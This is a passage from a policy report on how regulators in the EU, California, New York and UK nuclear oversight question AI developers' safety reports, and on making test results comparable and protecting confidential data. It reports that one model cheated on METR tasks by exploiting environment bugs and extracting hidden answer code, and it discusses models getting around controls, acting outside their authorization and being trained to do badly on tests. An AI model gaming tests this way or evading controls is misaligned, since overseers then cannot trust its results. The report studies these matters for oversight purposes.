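| The decision the answer fed | How the developer decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced it | Nothing specific |
| What would change the conclusion | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail | Nothing specific |

Under Measure 7.1, developers mostly report background, such as the model's design, its training and the principles it should follow. The answers could be similar for a safe model and a dangerous one. Two of these items are more useful. The developer must explain how risks and safeguards differ between versions of the model, which helps an official check that the company tested the version it released. The developer must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If a company relies on a model to check its successor,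 the official has good reason to ask who checks the first model.

Measure 7.2 calls for the developer's reasons for going ahead, including the safety margin it left. Under another measure of the Code, that margin must allow for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. The Code also makes companies define measurable tiers of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, so, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out, they have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable. An official can use the tiers to work out roughly what score should have stopped the release.

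Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how it assumes people will use the model. The required human comparison need not involve experts. An official should therefore find out who the humans were, because a model that beats undergraduates at virology is much less worrying than one that beats virologists.

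The same measure requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five are enough to show whether a test was reasonable, for example whether the model understood the task or just refused it, but too few to find rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of its runs, five random samples will miss it about 90% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and with 100 samples the chance of missing it falls to 13%. Developers must also hand over any individual runs that significantly affect understanding of a risk, but they choose those runs themselves.

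Measure 7.4 requires the developer to include reports from outside evaluators, where confidentiality allows, and to explain its choice of evaluator. If no outside evaluator took part in its tests, the developer must justify why. Measure 7.5 concerns changes that could affect other models too. One of the Code's examples is a model whose chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, has become harder for people to read. This could weaken every later safety check that relies on reading the reasoning.

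Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update the report if something seriously undermines the developer's case for safety. The triggers include near misses and better test methods that show the old assessment was materially inaccurate. The California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident mostly leave out near misses. A developer must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when it will release a more capable model within a month.

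The Code has two weaknesses that careful follow-up could fix. Commitment 7 does not require developers to list the tests they considered but did not run, and it lets them judge which results are relevant. It also does not explicitly require the number of runs, so a report could describe a test in detail without stating whether the model had one attempt or a hundred.

A more serious weakness is that the AI Office could be without the test results for about the first three weeks of a model's release. Under Measure 7.7, the office normally receives an unredacted report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days. The interim report must give the company's reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes in the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5),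 but it does not have to include the test results.

### What the states ask about internal use

California's clause on the internal-use summary contains none of this detail. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* sets out New York's clause, which is almost the same. A company could write, "We assessed internal use this quarter and judged the risk to be low." If that was its honest conclusion, the statement seems to satisfy the clause. A company with a safe model would write this, but so would one whose tests had missed a dangerous model, so the statement's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

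New York at first tried to write its own law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the law with California's. This alignment may have made the duties clearer for companies, but it also added California's vague reporting clause.

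The guidance from DIGIT's parent department does not appear to fill the gap. National Law Review reports that the guidance sets the quarterly deadline for the summaries and lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more, but the article mentions no instructions on what a summary must contain. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* describes the duty as filing "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks", which is more than the statute requires.

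New York can do better without going back to the legislature, because the department has broad authority to make rules. A short list of questions would greatly improve the summaries:

- What is the most capable model that the company used internally this quarter, and is it more capable than any model it has released?
- Which tests did the company run on that model before internal use began, and which did it postpone?
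- How many times did an AI agent act outside its authorization, and what share of the agents' activity did the company monitor?
- What result would have led the company to restrict internal use?

Reviewers need answers to both halves of the third question, because a company that monitored 1% of its agents' activity and saw no violations has learned very little.

### How the British nuclear regulator asks follow-up questions

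However good a form is, some answers will be vague or will raise new doubts. The British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation or ONR, has a formal way of pursuing them. It uses it in the Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary review of a reactor design that takes place before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. Inspectors can ask three kinds of question:

1. A *Regulatory Query* asks for clarification or more information. It does not necessarily mean that the inspector has found anything wrong.
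2. A *Regulatory Observation* identifies a possible shortfall. The company has to do new work to resolve it and submit a plan with a timetable.
3. A *Regulatory Issue* identifies a serious shortfall that could prevent ONR from accepting the design. It also requires new work and a plan.

If a company answers a query badly, the inspector can escalate it to an observation or an issue. An inspector who sees a serious problem can raise either one directly. ONR publishes its observations and issues, with sensitive details removed.

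The simple query may be the most useful of the three. Because it isn't an accusation, a company can answer it frankly without conceding that the design is faulty, and an inspector can send one on a hunch. If every question signaled suspicion, officials might ask too few and companies might send each one to their lawyers.

ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) shows how much questioning a full review involves. The HPR1000 is a reactor that China General Nuclear Power Corporation and its partners proposed to build at Bradwell-on-Sea in Essex. Over five years, ONR raised 1,681 queries and 56 observations, and the companies responded to all of them. Nearly two-thirds of the queries, 1,098, came in the fourth and last step, when inspectors checked samples of the evidence behind the companies' claims. That step lasted 23 months and involved more than 40 specialist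 inspectors and 656 technical meetings.

The companies made 95 changes to the design as a result of the review. For example, ONR's report on mechanical engineering describes improvements to the fuel-handling equipment and the crane over the spent-fuel pool. Inspectors also closed four observations, one of them about lifting heavy loads. ONR found no fundamental shortfall, but it left 243 findings for a future operator to resolve.

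When regulators earlier reviewed the UK EPR reactor, the firms EDF and AREVA proposed 82 design changes, according to another ONR document. They proposed 54 of these in response to formal issues still open at the end of the review's fourth step. The other 28 came from regulators' challenges or from experience with the same reactor elsewhere, so regulators cannot take credit for every change.

These counts show how much work the reviewers did, but they are weak evidence of how safe the reactors are. In *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024), ONR warns against judging a design's maturity by its number of open findings, or comparing the numbers for different reactors, because some findings matter far more than others. The number of queries can mislead in the same way. If an AI office sent one company 200 questions and another 20, the first company's report might be worse, or the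 official reviewing it might just ask more questions.

An AI office could not copy the whole system. The HPR1000 review took five years, and an AI developer may release several models in a single year. ONR also fixes the design on an agreed date and tightly controls later changes, while a developer may keep training a model during the review. But an office could adopt the three levels of question within weeks and apply them to a sample of reports. ONR also samples, looking broadly at a company's main claims and then examining the evidence in detail where a weakness would be most serious, with some checks in less important areas.

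### California's inventory of its own automated systems

A small example from California shows how follow-up questions can bring out information that a first survey did not. A 2023 state law requires agencies to disclose each year any "high-risk automated decision systems" they use, meaning systems that assist or replace human decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. In the first survey, agencies declared none. In 2026 the state's technology department reported six in use, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*. Their uses include predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, checking unemployment claims for fraud and monitoring university students' remote exams.

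Some of these systems had been in use for years. The corrections department had been using COMPAS, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, for at least ten years. A fraud detection system had paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 Californians in the last week of 2020. Journalists had already pointed out that an answer of "none" was hard to believe.

The technology department said it found more systems because it examined the agencies' answers more thoroughly, partly by meeting with agencies and questioning them. That is plausible, but the press criticism and the agencies' greater familiarity with the survey may also have helped. Nobody compared agencies that were questioned with agencies that were not.

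The original survey question required each agency to decide whether its own software met a legal definition. Staff who regarded a risk score as one input to a human decision could sincerely answer no, even though the definition covers systems that only assist. An official could follow up by asking for a list of all software that scores, ranks or flags people, and what happens to someone who gets a bad score. The official, rather than the agency, would then decide which software met the definition. AI incident reports have the same flaw, because a developer first decides for itself whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. Officials would learn more by also asking for every event in which a model got around a control, whatever the developer called it.

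Questioning also produced some false alarms. The department first flagged six other systems as high-risk, including one that analyzes draft laws, and then cleared them. It cleared as many systems as it confirmed to be in use, which is acceptable if clearing one takes only a meeting.

The agencies were also easier to question than AI developers will be. They were public bodies answering another part of their own government and had no product to sell, yet they reported nothing. A company with a release date and competitors has much stronger reasons to interpret a question narrowly.

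### Could detailed questions do harm?

One objection is that detailed questions will show developers what to hide. If a company knows that an office always asks about one biology test, it can train a model to do badly on that test, or focus its best safety work on what the test covers and neglect other dangers. Over time, the office would learn less and less from a reassuring result.

A review office has good reason to ask every developer the same core questions and add others that no one can predict. Suppose a problem lies in one of 20 areas, and each quarter the office picks 4 at random to examine in depth. If examining the right area always reveals the problem, the office has a 59% chance of finding it within a year. The developer has to prepare all 20 areas because it does not know which will come up.

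ONR is more open about its plans. It tells a company which parts of the design it intends to sample, but warns the company not to limit its work to those parts. Disclosing the sample is less risky in the nuclear industry because the company must produce a complete safety case, including for the parts ONR doesn't sample. The state AI laws require no such case, so California and New York have more to gain from not announcing what they will examine.

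The objection also leaves out companies that fail to test for a danger because they have not thought of it. If an office asks how many runs a company made, a careless company may start counting them. Such companies can use a published list of hard questions as guidance.

Another objection is that detailed questions could lock in outdated tests. Researchers are still learning how to test frontier models, and a law that named today's best test might keep companies running it long after a better one existed. Ziosi and her co-authors have the same worry about early AI rules in general.

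Reporting requirements go out of date mainly when they prescribe a method. An instruction such as "Run this set of 300 questions and report the score" could be out of date within a year. A question such as "What is the strongest evidence that your model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and what would change your mind?" will still make sense when the tests are completely different. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes this second approach. It describes British nuclear safety rules as "largely goal-setting, rather than prescriptive" and is flexible about how a company organizes its case, as long as an inspector can follow a "golden thread" from each claim through the argument to the evidence.

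Similarly, under the EU Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025), appropriate measures will often mean using at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a company can conclusively rule out a risk with a less advanced one. The standard therefore rises as the science improves.

This flexibility has drawbacks. If every company chooses its own tests, officials will struggle to compare reports, and they may eventually want standard formats for test results. Officials also need more skill to judge an unfamiliar argument than to check whether a company ran a prescribed test. Even so, a state office that receives one vague sentence about internal use every three months could reasonably ask for much more.

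## Making reports comparable

An official who puts the same question to several companies still has to work out whose answer is the most worrying. Reports are *comparable* if a difference between them reflects a difference in risk, rather than in how the developers ran or described their tests. The gap between two test scores has three possible causes:

difference in scores = difference between the models + difference in test conditions + chance

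The official wants to know how much the models differ but sees only the total difference in their scores. That total is a good guide to the difference between the models only if the test conditions match and the developers ran the tests enough times to make chance unimportant.

### Three comparisons an official may want to make

Comparing developers helps an office decide where to send its few reviewers. This is the hardest comparison, because each company chooses its own tests and runs them in its own software, and outsiders seldom repeat them. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Only one party had published a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Among the remaining pairs, 7.2% had scores that differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Scores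 differed by more than the threshold in 51.9% of a narrower group of 181 cases, in which several organizations had reported the same measure. Some of these differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. The collection also covers AI tests of every kind, and independent results are more common for safety benchmarks than for general ones.

Comparing successive models from one developer shows whether a risk is growing. The developer can rerun an old test on its new model, so the conditions are easier to match. But developers also get better at testing, so a higher score may partly reflect better prompts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids this problem in one set of hacking tasks by limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*,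 the limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. An office that wants both the trend and the present danger therefore needs two results, one from the old set-up and one from the best set-up available now.

Reports should be comparable across jurisdictions because the same model may be covered in reports to Brussels, Sacramento and Albany. Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors expect many governments to want confidence that a model has been suitably tested before they allow its release, and each could design its own form. California and New York define their terms almost identically, so an official in one state could easily use a summary written for the other, but comparing either state's reports with the EU's would be much harder. If the EU's AI Office counted twelve serious incidents in a year and California counted three, the difference could come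 entirely from the definitions, because the EU counts the theft of a model's weights even if nobody has been hurt. Deadlines also differ, so in the week after an incident only some offices may know about it.

### What a report must state about a test

Before comparing two results, an official needs to know eight things about each of them.

| Condition | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exactly which version the developer tested, and how it differs from the one it released |
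| Safeguards | Whether refusals and filters were on or off |
| Elicitation | What the testers did to bring out the most the model could do, such as special prompts or extra training |
| Tools and computing budget | What software the model could use, and how many tokens or how much time it had |
| Scoring rule | What counted as success, including how the testers treated cheating and partial answers |
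| Number of runs | How many times the model attempted each task |
| Human baseline | Who the human testers were, and whether they did the same task under the same conditions |
| Uncertainty | The range of true values that is consistent with the result |

Any one of these can change a score substantially. One example is the *scaffold*, the software around a model that lets it use tools or break a job into steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over the best model with a minimal scaffold. Human baselines are often less precise than they appear. For example, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

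Published results seldom include these details. Reuel and colleagues checked for far fewer, only the settings needed to rerun a test. For most tests, these were the randomness of the model's answers and their maximum length. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of the results. The researchers also looked at 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published scores. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none. Developers could easily report these settings, because they have to choose them before running the test.

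### One model, three time horizons

METR (2026), a research nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task had ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

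The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which are needed to measure a long time horizon. The estimate's upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

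Suppose one developer counts cheating as failure and reports 11 hours, while another counts any answer that passes the automatic check as a success and reports 270 hours. An official would probably conclude that the second developer's model was far more capable, even if both had tested the same model.

The best rule depends on which danger the official is worried about. METR's usual rule makes sense if the worry is a model that can carry out long research projects alone, because an answer obtained by cheating is poor evidence that the model could have done the work. If the worry is a model that gets around controls, the cheating is itself the important result, and a report that gave only the 11.3-hour time horizon would omit it. A report should therefore give both the time horizon under a stated rule and the rate of cheating. It should also describe the conditions under which the cheating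 rate was measured, since METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the instructions can affect it.

METR still used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, along with the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. An official who received only the time horizon could not have made that judgment.

### One model, two harnesses

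ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model must work out by playing. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

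| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%, but they come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The harness accounts for a gap of 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Because the gap varies so much, an official could not correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points to every score.

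The higher score quickly led to a misleading comparison. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but 37 points smaller than the misleading comparison suggested.

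OpenAI has a reasonable objection to the generic harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its own products.

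This argument is a strong one for safety reviewers. Criminals who misuse a model will use whatever settings work best, so a test with a weak harness could make a dangerous model look safe. But if each developer picks its own settings, an official can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a poor test. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels. An AI office could likewise ask for two clearly labeled results, one under common conditions to compare developers and one under the conditions in which the model performs best to judge danger.

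### Ten runs are too few

AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved after more development, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

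The success rate doubled, but this could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two checkpoints were equally good. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 runs. There are 167,960 ways to choose which 9 runs succeed, and in 31,060 of them (18.5%) the earlier checkpoint gets 3 successes or fewer. Including equally large gaps in the other direction doubles the probability to about 37% (p = 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference established.

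More runs would have helped. The table shows what the test would give if the success rates stayed at 30% and 60%.

| Runs of each checkpoint | Successes | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.04 |

With only ten runs each, the newer checkpoint would have had to succeed 9 times to put the difference below 5%.

The same caution applies to comparisons between companies. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the simulation in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. AISI's later post gives 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. One extra success brought it level with the earlier Mythos checkpoint, so these counts are no basis for ranking the two models.

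The results also don't establish that the two checkpoints are equally capable, because the earlier one's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the newer one's from 26% to 88%. AISI had other evidence that the newer one was stronger. The newer checkpoint finished a second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had failed to complete it. An official could also ask for the average number of steps completed, which, unlike a count of complete successes, distinguishes a run that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 2.

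For some decisions, the official doesn't need to know which checkpoint is better. A single success shows that a model can carry out the whole attack on an undefended network, and both checkpoints had several. The exact success rate matters more for estimating how fast the danger is growing or judging whether a new safeguard has reduced it.

### Proposed reporting formats

The most detailed format for a single kind of test is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups:

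- how the test relates to a real threat;
- how the testers built and scored it;
- how they elicited the model's abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how humans or another comparison performed;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

The criteria include most of the eight conditions above. They also include giving a sample question with an answer and stating how long the developer allowed itself to interpret the results before release.

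*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counts, 16 were partly met by at least one report and 7 were met by none. No report included a sample question, full details of elicitation or the specific evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. For its best-reported test, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 20 for o3 and 11 of 23 for Opus 4.

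The Gemini report shows how an omission can hide a risk. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When researchers added scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one of the tests.

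The o3 report gave both o3 and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. The models only had to pick one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers later required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two models.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had all helped write STREAM, and grading the reports required judgment. Two of them usually graded each test separately, the group then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. All three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the gaps show what developers chose to report unprompted, not that anyone broke a rule. STREAM's larger limitation, a deliberate one, is that it assesses only how well a company reports a test, so a meticulous report on a useless test could earn full marks.

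<br>

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares companies on a much wider range of subjects, from training data to the number of users. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Most companies published some tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had solved the problems or had already seen the answers.

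The index's results are hard to compare over time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies, and they had to gather the information themselves for six companies that did not submit reports. Stanford HAI acknowledges the change in criteria when it describes the fall. Some of the decline certainly reflects greater secrecy, since AI21 Labs disclosed the computation used to train its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The researchers could have separated this from the effect of the new indicators by also scoring a few of the 2025 companies on the old ones.

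A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. It also depends partly on how much effort the company put into taking part. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all landed in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If that is right, a public ranking of safety reports would mostly improve the worst ones.

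The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a reporting format meant to allow comparison across countries. In 2023, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire that lets companies explain how they follow the code. Its seven sections include risk assessment, security, incident management and the labeling of AI-generated content. Twenty organizations took part in the first round, and the OECD published their answers. The OECD found that few companies beyond the largest technology firms used tools such as watermarks to mark AI-generated content.

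Every organization answers the same questions on the OECD form, so a reader can quickly find what two companies say about the same practice. But the answers are free text about a company as a whole, the OECD does not verify them, and the form does not require test results in a common format. An official could learn from the answers that two developers both hire outside testers, but not which developer has the more dangerous model.

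### What common inputs add: the 2009 bank stress test

None of these formats gives developers a common test to run. US bank regulators set such a test for banks in early 2009, when investors doubted that the largest banks could survive the financial crisis. They gave the 19 largest bank holding companies the same two economic scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, house prices fell by 22% in the first year and unemployment averaged 10.3% in the second. Each bank estimated its losses and submitted them on standard templates.

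Because every bank used the same scenarios, none could look healthier by assuming a milder recession. Differences in the estimates came mainly from the banks' loans and from how honestly or carefully each bank had done the calculation. Regulators could look for carelessness by comparing the banks with one another. They also supplied typical ranges of losses, such as 18% to 20% on credit cards over two years in the harsher scenario, and banks had to justify using a lower figure. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published each bank's results, which showed that ten of the 19 needed more capital, a total of about $75 billion.

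Comparing reports across companies could help an AI office decide which results to question. If five developers have similarly capable models, and four report similar scores on a common hacking test while the fifth reports a much lower one, the office can ask the fifth how it elicited its model's capabilities.

In other ways, AI models are much harder to compare than banks. Regulators could add up a bank's losses on mortgages and credit cards because both are in dollars, but a virology score and a hacking score have no common unit. Regulators also knew from earlier recessions roughly how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, while nobody has comparable data on how a higher virology score changes the chance of an attack. A model might also behave differently in a common test than in use, whereas a loan behaves the same way whether or not a regulator is watching. METR observed that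 GPT-5.6 Sol had considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment.

An error in a shared input also affects every result that depends on it. Even in the harsher scenario, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009, below the actual 9.3%. The error did little damage because 2010 was milder than the scenario. If every AI developer ran the same test and it missed an important danger, all the reports would be reassuring, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

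### The case against standard forms

Standard forms encourage box-ticking. Employees may learn to fill in every field without thinking about the risk, and officials may mistake a complete form for a safe model. Forms also take time to fill in. Reuel and colleagues write that checklists duplicate work across teams and that developers have not widely adopted them. Their system automatically collects details from existing sources and shows readers what is missing. An office could similarly reduce this work by accepting the log from a developer's testing software, which would normally contain the model version, the settings and the number of runs.

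A company could also train its model to do badly on a common test, as it could with any predictable question. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and AI companies that tried several variants of a model to find one that did well on a particular benchmark. An office can make this harder by keeping some of the common tasks secret and replacing them regularly.

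Common tests also go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and soon afterward a newer checkpoint finished both of AISI's simulated networks. Mythos Preview also completed the six longest tasks in AISI's narrow hacking set on every attempt. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is the most capable. AISI expects simulations without active defenders to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it is building harder ones.

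These are good arguments against a report that consists only of a form, but they are much weaker against a short fixed core with room for free argument. The core would require developers to report the eight conditions for every important test, plus results from a few common tests under both a shared set-up and the developer's best one. Developers could answer any item with "not done" or "withheld" if they gave a reason. In the free part, they would argue why the model is safe enough, and could explain why a common test is misleading for that model.

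The eight conditions should rarely need updating, because officials will need to know the model version and the number of runs whatever the test is. The common tests will go out of date quickly, so the office rather than the legislature should choose them. Whenever it replaces one, it should have developers run the old and new tests on the same models at least once. Officials can then tell whether lower scores on the new test mean that models have become less capable or that the test is harder.

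## Protecting sensitive information while letting reviewers see it

Detailed answers are more useful to a reviewer but more dangerous if they leak. An official may ask for transcripts of test runs, the scores of an unreleased model and the known ways around a safeguard, all of which a competitor or a criminal would like to have. A developer will be more forthcoming if it trusts the office to protect this information.

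### Four kinds of sensitive information

| Kind | Example | Who suffers from a leak | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | How the developer trained its newest model | The developer | No, but the secret loses value as rivals catch up |
| Help for attackers | A prompt that defeats a safeguard, or a missing step in making a pathogen | Strangers | A developer can repair a safeguard, but nobody can recall a recipe |
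| Personal data | Users' conversations in the records of an incident | The people concerned | Mostly no |
| A whistleblower's identity | A complaint that mentions a fact only three employees knew | The employee, and the public if colleagues then keep quiet | No |

A protection that works for one kind of sensitive information may fail for another. An official with no ties to the industry can safely read a trade secret, but a working pathogen recipe is dangerous no matter who receives it, and most reviewers don't need it. Deleting names protects the users in a transcript but may not protect a whistleblower, because the company can work out who knew the facts. "Trade secret" is also the easiest label to misuse, since a company may be tempted to apply it to a result that is merely embarrassing.

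### Redacting public documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets developers redact the documents they publish where "necessary" to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same rule.

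Neither law requires the developer to send the unredacted text to the state. If Cal OES doubted a redaction, it could ask to see the original but has no express power to demand it. The attorney general could probably get it with a subpoena. In New York, DIGIT could probably solve the problem with a rule requiring developers to submit complete copies.

Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to any requirement to justify redactions. According to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), they wanted the law not to require any disclosure of confidential information. Officials can question a redaction if it is marked and explained, but under the groups' approach they might not have noticed that anything was missing.

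Developers can often avoid the rule in a transparency report by leaving an awkward detail out of a summary instead of redacting it. The rule is more useful for safety frameworks, which must cover ten listed subjects.

### The rules for confidential documents

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) closely follows California's law on documents that go only to officials, but differs on several points. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act sets the rules for such documents, including those that general-purpose AI developers send to the AI Office.

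| | California | New York | EU (Article 78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the public-records law | Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security |
| Staff who may read internal-use summaries | Those with "a specific need to know" | Those "authorized to know" | No separate rule; everyone who applies the Act has a duty of confidentiality |
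| Security | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" | "Adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" |
| Deletion | No rule | No rule | As soon as officials no longer need the data |
| Limit on requests | No rule | No rule | Only data "strictly necessary" to assess risk and use their powers |

The EU has no blanket exemption from public access. Anyone in the EU can request a document that the Commission holds, and the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist could therefore argue for the release of a Model Report on public-interest grounds. California's exemption for internal-use summaries has no public-interest test.

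New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send summaries to the state is in section 1422. A court would probably interpret the clause according to its obvious purpose, but the legislature could easily correct the error before a developer has to rely on the exemption.

Whistleblowers have less protection than the companies they report. California's new rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's older whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

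In California, the attorney general or Cal OES may pass a whistleblower's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list leaves out the risk to the employee. This may be an oversight, because the attorney general has to protect employees' confidentiality in a separate annual report on whistleblower complaints. The two offices could take the same precaution with every report they pass on.

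The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The EU's AI Office offers the strongest technical protection, a secure inbox that lets insiders answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the office's two other complaint channels are not anonymous.

### Reading documents without keeping copies

An office can avoid storing documents that contain the most dangerous details. US courts do something like this in patent cases. Under the model order of the federal court for Northern California, one company's experts may read another's source code in a secured room, on a computer without internet access. They may not copy the code onto a drive, and they receive only limited printouts.

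A reviewer of AI safety reports could read the most sensitive test transcripts in the same way, at the developer's office or in a secure government room, and take away only a written conclusion. Article 78 has a similar rule for certain AI systems that police and immigration authorities build themselves. The technical documents stay on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with a suitable security clearance may see them.

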